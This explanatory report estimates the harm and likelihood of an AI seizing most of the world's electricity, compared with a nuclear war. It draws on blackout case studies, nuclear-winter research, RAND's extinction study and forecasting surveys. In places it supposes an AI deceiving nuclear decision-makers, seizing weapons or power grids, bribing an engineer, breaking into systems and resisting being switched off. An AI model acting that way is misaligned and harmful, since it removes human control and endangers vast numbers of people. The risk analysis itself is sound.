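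Sabotage could create the misaligned AI that a state was trying to prevent. The Modern War Institute suggests that false data or tampering might damage the safeguards that keep a superintelligence obedient, especially in a system connected to nuclear command. This is speculative, since an attack might just as easily leave the AI useless. But the possibility gives rivals a shared reason not to sabotage such systems, and the institute thinks nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, not to.

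## Would a long blackout or a nuclear war end civilisation?

No blackout on record has ended a society, but none has lasted for years over most of the world. A large nuclear war could plausibly cause civilisation to collapse, mainly through famine if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. Extinction is much harder to cause. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

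### From hours to months without electricity

Some services fail at once when a city loses all its electricity, whether through a fault or because an AI has taken the supply. Lifts and electric trains stop. Upper floors lose water because electric pumps lift it there, though a town with a water tower may have pressure for about a day. Shops can't take cards, and cash machines don't work. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries that last a few hours. Hospitals switch to diesel generators.

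Over the next few days, the main problem is fuel. Petrol stations store it in underground tanks but need electricity to pump it. Hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges all need diesel at the same time, often from the same suppliers. Sewage overflows where the pumps have stopped. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer, so people depend on shops that are also running out.

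Within weeks, dirty water and a lack of medicine could kill more people than died in the first few days. Kidney patients who need dialysis, for example, usually die within a week or two without it. After a few months, food production would suffer too, because farms need diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation and fertiliser from factories, and farmers who miss a planting season lose that harvest. A government could slow this considerably by reserving diesel for waterworks, hospitals and food lorries, but only until the diesel ran out.

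### Texas in 2021, Spain and Portugal in 2025

During a severe freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ERCOT cut off 20,000 MW of demand to save the rest of the grid. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) from FERC, the US energy regulator. For over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was out of action, nearly half the state's record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021).

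FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* explains that the main cause of the blackouts was frozen equipment at power stations, followed by frozen gas wells and processing plants. The Texas health department eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. The blackouts also disrupted the water supply, and more than 14 million Texans had to boil their tap water or had none.

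Unlike Texas, which had too little generation, Spain had plenty on 28 April 2025, but its grid lost control of voltage, the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, and each disconnection can push it higher for the rest. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

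Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, a combined 31,538 MW, in about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the blackout affected around 60 million people. ENTSO-E investigated only the grid, but news reports linked a handful of deaths to the blackout, including a couple and their son who apparently died of carbon monoxide from a generator. More than ten times as many people lost power as in Texas, but power returned within a day and the weather was mild.

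### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators therefore need a "black start", which works roughly like this:

1. They start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, such as hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with diesel starters.
2. They send power from these along a line to a larger power station, which can then start.
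3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would shut down the new "island" of supply.
4. They match the timing of the current in neighbouring islands and join them together.

During the Iberian blackout, some of the first attempts to restore power failed and certain lines kept disconnecting, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00. Spain had help from France and Morocco, whose grids were still working.

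The Texas grid, which has few connections to its neighbours, came within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout during the 2021 storm, according to NBC DFW, a Dallas television station. A black start might have gone badly, because nine of the 13 main generators reserved for one had trouble during the storm, the Wall Street Journal reported that year. Delay also makes a black start harder. The switches and radios at substations run on batteries that usually last for hours, and once those run out, crews have to bring a generator to each site.

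### Why short blackouts are a poor guide

These failures ended quickly because most of the equipment was intact, the engineers had food and water, and the rest of the world still had power. A worldwide blackout lasting years would remove all three advantages.

In Texas, 246 people died in four days among 4.5 million without power. At that rate, a year-long blackout would kill about 22,000 of them, or 0.5%. This estimate could be far too high, because many of the Texas deaths came from unusual cold, or far too low, because people in Texas still had food at home and more coming by lorry.

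Puerto Rico provides better evidence about long blackouts. Hurricane Maria cut off the whole island in September 2017, and the last customers got their power back about 11 months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population. Some of those people would have died even if the power had stayed on. But ships and aircraft kept bringing food, diesel and generators from the mainland, and in a worldwide blackout there would be no unaffected region to send them.

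The electricity scenario could also leave people with some power. If an AI took nine-tenths of the world's electricity, people would still have about 3,200 TWh a year, roughly what the world generated in the mid-1960s. Supplying and treating water takes only about 4% of the world's electricity today. A government that controlled the remaining tenth could keep water, hospitals and food storage going, though most factories and offices would close. The AI's demand would therefore cause civilisation to collapse by itself only if the AI took nearly all the electricity or stopped people from rationing what was left.

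### Would 90% of Americans die within a year?

By the best-known estimate, a long national blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. That estimate comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. Congress had set up a commission to study the threat.

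The 90% figure entered the public debate at a hearing on 10 July 2008, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population is dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experienced such a loss in a country of 300 million people, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million.

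Later statements were much less cautious than Graham's and gave different death tolls. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told Congress that a long blackout could kill "9 of 10 Americans" (Pry (2014)). The former CIA director James Woolsey cited two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, according to Power Magazine. Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, put the commission's estimate at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", as quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. Tens of millions could mean 10% of the population, so these figures can hardly all describe the same finding.

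Graham reasons by comparison with the past. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, when hardly anyone depended on distant factories for food. But it had 50 million in 1880, still without electric grids or tractors, and it exported grain. However, about half of American workers farmed in 1880, and they had millions of horses. Today fewer than 2% farm, and most people have never grown their own food. The comparison gives a rough idea of how many people an economy without machines might eventually support. We can't use it to estimate how many would die in the first year, because that depends on existing stocks and on whether anyone could move them.

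Those stocks can be very large. A recent American maize harvest of about 380 million tonnes contains enough calories to feed the whole country for about five years, though most of it normally goes to animals, fuel and exports. The maize would be in silos in the Midwest, far from hungry people in New York. Freight trains run on diesel, so they could carry it there for as long as the fuel and signalling lasted. Graham estimated that an average city has about three days' food, so the trains would have to start running almost at once. If the blackout began in late summer, before the harvest, the silos would be much emptier.

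The 90% figure is a guess about the worst case, and nobody has shown step by step how nine people in ten would die. Its supporters are right that a modern city cannot function without deliveries, and that disease and violence could kill people who had enough to eat. A death toll in the tens of millions is plausible if the whole country lost power for a year and had no outside help.

Much of the public argument is about whether an EMP could cause such a long blackout at all. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund, concluded in 2017 that a pulse would probably overheat only a few of the country's large transformers. A commentary from the commission's side in The Washington Times (2017) called the institute's analysis erroneous and cited huge blackouts that began with damage to less than 1% of a grid. One was the North American blackout of 2003, which cut off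 about 50 million people. Yet Graham himself had told Congress that this blackout damaged nothing in the power system and that power was back within two days. The dispute matters less for the electricity scenario, because an AI taking electricity for computing would need working transformers.

### Growing food without industry

David Denkenberger, an engineer, founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters to study how people could eat after a catastrophe. In 2024 he and several colleagues, led by Jessica Moersdorf, estimated how far harvests would fall if the world lost its industry. They based their estimates on how yields now vary with the use of fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. Once farmers had used up their stocks, worldwide yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by about a third to a half. Yields would fall most where farming is heavily industrialised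 and very little in much of Africa, where farmers already use few of these inputs.

Half of today's harvest might be enough to feed everyone. Mike Berners-Lee and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the world's crops contained about 5,900 kilocalories per person per day, including those that farmers feed to animals or sell for fuel. Half of that is 2,950, and people need about 2,350 on average. But it would be enough only if people ate most of the crops themselves, lost little in storage and could move food from places with a surplus to places with a shortage.

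Denkenberger and others have suggested ways to do some of this without a working oil industry. For example, a lorry can run on gas from heated wood, as hundreds of thousands of European vehicles did during the Second World War. People would need to build the equipment and teach others to use it within months, perhaps without telephones. North Korea suffered a partial failure in the 1990s, when it lost its cheap Soviet fuel, its fertiliser and electricity output fell, and floods ruined harvests. The famine that followed probably killed 3 to 5% of the population, although the government survived and foreign food aid arrived.

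This research gives some reason to think that the world could feed most people without electricity, but it covers what is physically possible more than how frightened governments and hungry people in cities would act.

### Nuclear war: direct deaths and famine

In a nuclear war, blast, heat, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets within minutes to weeks. Soot from burning cities might then reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. There it would absorb sunlight for years and cool the ground, which is called nuclear winter. Crops could fail, and people in countries that took no part in the war could starve.

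The most widely cited famine estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to simulate crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed. The table gives four of their cases. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war of the United States and its allies against Russia.

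| Warheads used | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine could therefore kill roughly ten times as many people as the weapons themselves. In the worst case, the people without food make up about 80% of the 6.7 billion in the model, which uses the population of 2010. (The last two columns should not be added together, because the model doesn't remove the people killed directly before it counts who needs food.)

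These figures assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the crops now fed to animals, and that each country gives enough food to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Continued trade, strict rationing or a quick switch to hardier crops would make the famine less severe. But the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, all of which would make it worse. A nuclear war would also destroy power stations and refineries, so survivors might have to cope with a long blackout during the nuclear winter.

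### How much soot would rise?

Scientists broadly agree that millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest India–Pakistan war and found that less than a tenth of the 5 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had ended its fire simulation too soon. In 2020 scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that fires with dense fuel would cause years of cooling, while fires with sparse fuel would have little lasting effect.

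Two sets of real fires support parts of both arguments, though neither was in a modern city after a nuclear explosion. In 1991 the oil wells that Iraqi troops had set alight in Kuwait burned for months, but most of the smoke stayed low and the world did not cool noticeably. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere. Sunlight warmed the soot, which made it rise further, and it stayed up for over eight months.

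The most recent major assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the dispute. Its committee reviewed existing research without running any models and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its task. It found major uncertainties about how much of a city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. For example, a blast wave can blow out flames or leave smouldering rubble that later starts a larger fire.

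The committee also proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. The largest has fewer than half the warheads in Xia's worst case, because the committee thought it more plausible that combatants would use about 50% of their weapons than all of them. The committee wanted researchers to study the "realm of possible outcomes" instead of extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

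Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' employers help explain the split. University researchers mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a strong nuclear posture, mostly doubt it. That is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. Ross acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral, since some of the first nuclear-winter researchers hoped to discourage a first strike. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

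According to Xia's table, if a war expected to produce 47 million tonnes of soot produced only 16 million, the number of people without food would fall from 2.5 billion to 926 million, which would still be the worst famine in history. If less than a tenth of the expected soot rose, as the Los Alamos team found in the case it studied, most of the worldwide famine from cooling would be avoided. People could still go hungry because the war had destroyed ports, fertiliser plants and trade.

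### What RAND's extinction study tested

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They considered whether an AI would be able to kill everyone, and left aside whether it would want to.

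The RAND team considered three routes to nuclear war, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might take unauthorised control of the weapons. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the team's worst case, in which an AI fires all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

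RAND therefore found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. This is consistent with Xia's worst case, in which about 1.4 billion people would still have food. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The comparison with the meteor that killed the dinosaurs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller disaster might still kill off a species that depends on farming.

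The study is less reassuring about AI in general. The team could not rule out extinction by engineered diseases, and found that a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The study concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. It did not consider the collapse of civilisation, so a war that killed five billion people would count as support for its hypothesis.

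The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after a bombing that killed about 1,150 people in a population of nine million. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later by any means. This is a good objection to treating the study as a verdict on AI, but it is not evidence that nuclear weapons are deadlier than the study assumes. It also concerns an AI that rules people by using or threatening force, whereas after an unintended nuclear war there may be nobody in control, and nobody who wants the survivors dead.

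RAND notes that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. An AI with its own robots and power stations could be that catastrophe, and RAND's judgement about a single nuclear war does not cover that possibility.

### Speed, reach and recovery

The table compares two scenarios: an AI takes nearly all the world's electricity, and a large nuclear war puts enough soot in the stratosphere to cool the planet.

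| | Loss of electricity | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| When most deaths occur | Over weeks and months, as stocks run out | From blast and fire within weeks, then from famine over about two years |
| Worst affected | Cities that depend on pumps and deliveries | Targeted cities, then countries that import food or lose their harvests |
| Least affected | Farming areas that already use little electricity or fuel | Food exporters far from the targets, especially in the Southern Hemisphere |
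| What survives at first | Nearly all buildings, machines and records | Much less in the countries at war |
| Main obstacle to recovery | The AI keeps the supply | Cold, ruined industry and broken trade |

Once a nuclear war has begun, people have much less time to prevent its worst effects than they would in an electricity shortage. Nobody can call back the missiles, and the soot takes years to fall out of the stratosphere. People could stop an electricity shortage at any point by regaining control of the supply. If they did so within a few weeks, most of the equipment would still work. After several years, they might have to rebuild the grid with few trained engineers and hardly any spare parts.

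If the AI still depended on human workers, it would fail soon after society collapsed, and the survivors could reuse what was left. If it had enough robots to maintain itself, the survivors might never recover, even if it left them alone.

After a nuclear war, some countries could feed themselves and still lose much of modern life. New Zealand normally exports far more food than it eats, and Xia's results suggest it could feed its people even in the worst case. But the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports nearly all its medicines and machinery. Its people would probably survive, but its tractors, hospitals and power stations would slowly run short of parts that no other country was making.

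## How likely are these scenarios?

Nobody appears to have published a probability for either scenario as a whole. Forecasters have estimated the chance of a large nuclear war from any cause and the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind, but nobody seems to have asked them about an AI that takes the public's electricity.

### Forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe

The most detailed nuclear survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The last column below spreads each median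 evenly over 21 years.

| | Median | Middle half of answers | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The survey also covered "inadvertent" detonations, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The median specialist gave this a 1.3% chance of happening before 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1%. Both thought it would triple the risk of a catastrophe. For the specialists, that means a rise from 5% to 15%, so inadvertent detonations account for about 0.2 of their 5 percentage points (1.3% × 15%). They gave a deliberate detonation, ordered on accurate information, a 1% chance and thought it would quadruple the risk, which also comes to about 0.2 points. By this rough measure, the specialists were about as worried by a mistaken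 launch as by a deliberate one, though medians from different questions don't strictly multiply and the years to 2030 are only about a quarter of the period.

One question came fairly close to the nuclear scenario. Williams and her co-authors asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on how to assess AI in nuclear command and suspended the high-risk uses. The median specialist expected a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster expected 7%. In absolute terms, the median reductions were 0.5 and 0.04 percentage points. These figures could be too low as estimates of AI's contribution, because the agreement would leave out four nuclear-armed states and the ordinary intelligence software that feeds into nuclear decisions. They could be too high because they include wars that a government meant to start.

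Forecasts of any nuclear use are much higher. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers the period to 2050. In November 2025 the site's 501 forecasters put the chance at 25%. A year earlier the figure was 20%, with a range of 11% to 39%. The 25% doesn't contradict the 5% in the FRI survey, because even a single small warhead fired at a warship would count as nuclear use in the Metaculus question.

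Even the first step of the nuclear scenario is hard to forecast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028. Evidence that this happened can become public as late as 2038 and still count.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

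The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a panel of AI experts, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's median probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

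| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The announcement gives neither the number of experts nor the spread of their answers. The panel's slow scenario may also assume too much progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that it already assumes contested advances, such as progress in household robots, which leaves the table without a row for people who doubt those advances.

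The forecasts give a rough upper limit for the probability of the electricity scenario. A worldwide collapse would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity, and taking electricity is only one of many ways an AI might do that. If the panel's 5% is right, the electricity scenario therefore has less than a 5% chance of happening by 2050, even if AI advances rapidly, though nobody knows how much less.

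Other surveys report far higher numbers, mainly because they count much smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A cyberattack could meet that standard without killing anyone. FRI's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. These could cause a blackout, but it is unlikely that the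 AI would be taking the electricity for its own use.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers a broader question, and its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reprints the question, in which respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day and estimate how good or bad its long-run effect will be. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median probability of an "extremely bad" effect was 5% and the mean was 9%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. Because the question has no deadline and assumes the technology arrives, its 5% does not measure the same thing as FRI's figure.

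Metaculus forecasters consider AI and nuclear war about equally likely to cause a global catastrophe. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks what would be responsible if the world's population fell by at least 10% within five years. In August 2025, 410 forecasters gave AI 28%, with a range of 13% to 54%. In October 2024, 244 forecasters gave nuclear war 26%. The site has put the chance of such a fall by 2100 at 30%, which would imply roughly 8% for each cause. But these forecasts won't affect anyone's score for decades, and forecasters are much more likely to be alive to receive points if they correctly predict that civilisation will survive than if they correctly predict a catastrophe.

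### The 2022 tournament and its record

In 2022 FRI ran a tournament, now mainly of historical interest, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about how likely catastrophes were. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. Williams and colleagues report 8% for experts and 4% for superforecasters for a nuclear catastrophe of the same size, although only 12 nuclear specialists answered.

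Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the advances that happened, and domain experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Those averages cover only four results, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3%.

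Four surprises about progress weaken any low estimate of danger that depended on AI advancing slowly. They don't show who was right about danger, because a person could misjudge the speed of AI and still be right that people will control it. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted their timelines. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

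### Multiplying the steps

Nobody has forecast either scenario directly, but one could estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The table shows the overall probability of a five-step chain when every step has the same probability, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% |
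| 99% | 95% |

If a scenario's probability is estimated by multiplying the probabilities of four or more steps, raising each step from 50% to 60% more than doubles the result. Few people could say whether 50% or 60% better describes their view of a step nobody has observed. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, including 65% for the technology being feasible by 2070 and 40% for its failures growing until they disempower humanity, and got about 5%. He later raised his estimate to over 10%. Reviewers who used the same steps got estimates from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

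People who never do the multiplication tend to make the opposite error and judge a story likely because they can picture it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. People can make the same mistake about the electricity scenario. An AI that bribes a particular engineer to fake a transformer fault is easier to imagine than "an AI gains control of a grid", but it is less probable.

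Multiplying cautious guesses can go just as wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A 2% event can happen, but the method was flawed because a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

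The same applies to AI. Suppose we think it equally likely that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Asked about any one step in isolation, we would say 50%, and multiplying would give 3%. The correct answer is:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295, or about 30%

The naive answer is too low by a factor of nearly ten because it ignores what we would learn from each step. If the first step happened, we should be 90% sure that AI was hard to control and raise our probability for the second step to 82%. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result. For instance, an AI could deprive people of electricity by outbidding them, without breaking into anything.

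Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still useful, because anyone who finds the whole scenario plausible has to say which steps they think are nearly certain, and anyone who dismisses it has to say which step would fail.

### Will AI spread slowly?

The best-known case for expecting those steps to fail is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through society. Invention can be fast, but in fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag by decades because institutions and regulators move slowly. On this view, a grid operator would want years of reliable work on minor tasks before letting an AI control circuit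 breakers.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay published in September 2025, came out after many readers had taken OpenAI's slightly disappointing GPT-5 as support for the view that AI is a normal technology. The essay rejected that support because a thesis about how societies absorb technology shouldn't depend on one product, whether disappointing or impressive. This also makes the thesis hard to test quickly.

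Others expect AI to automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI may be very different from a normal technology. If an AI system could write the software, retrain the staff and persuade the regulator for its own adoption, the usual delays would shrink. FRI's experts mostly hold views between these two. Their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work is 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

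For the electricity scenario, the camps disagree mainly about three of the six steps: whether anyone will build a superintelligence with a misaligned goal, whether it could gain control of power stations or data centres, and whether people would fail to switch it off. Suppose a sceptic gives these steps probabilities of 5%, 10% and 10%, and a believer gives them 80%, 70% and 70%. If both give 50% to each of the other three steps, the overall probability is about 0.006% for the sceptic and about 5% for the believer, nearly 800 times as high.

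Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that people will give an AI control of a power grid, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could seize control of one, because an intruder doesn't need institutions to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, had no authority there. For break-ins like this, Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on defences improving as fast as attacks, which is possible but is a different claim from slow adoption.

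Part of the dispute is about timing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The median "concerned" participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought the danger was real but distant.

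The normal-technology argument is weaker against the nuclear scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. A state could deploy a mediocre warning program and have an ordinary accident with it. People disagree about how much AI will influence those who decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", but that finding is more relevant to automated launches than to the advice that officers pass to a president.

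### Why the nuclear numbers have more behind them

Anyone estimating the risk of nuclear war can draw on who owns the warheads, documented launch procedures and, for some years, the number of alarms that led to a threat assessment conference. Forecasters of superintelligence have no such record. They have only arguments and the behaviour of much weaker systems, and must guess whether either applies to a machine nobody has built.

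The periods covered by some nuclear forecasts have also ended. According to Williams and colleagues, 79 security specialists in 2005 gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that doesn't refute the median forecast, which gave an 80% chance of that outcome. Several decades of such forecasts would show whether specialists overestimate the risk.

The advantage is easy to exaggerate. In *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, James Scouras writes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The fault-tree study of false alarms put the median risk of a mistaken launch at 0.9% a year, nearly four times the yearly risk of all large nuclear wars implied by FRI's specialists. Some mistaken launches would kill fewer than 10 million people, but these are probably too small a share to explain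 the gap. The historical record also comes almost entirely from command systems without modern AI, so it is far more useful for estimating the overall risk of nuclear war than for estimating how much AI adds.

Williams and her co-authors note that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. Their own question covers 21 years, and the AI questions cover up to 75. A superforecaster's 1% estimate for nuclear catastrophe by 2045 deserves some weight because she knows the history and has been right about other things. Her estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 deserves less. If she estimated the chance that an AI takes the world's electricity, her answer would mostly reflect how she felt about the argument.
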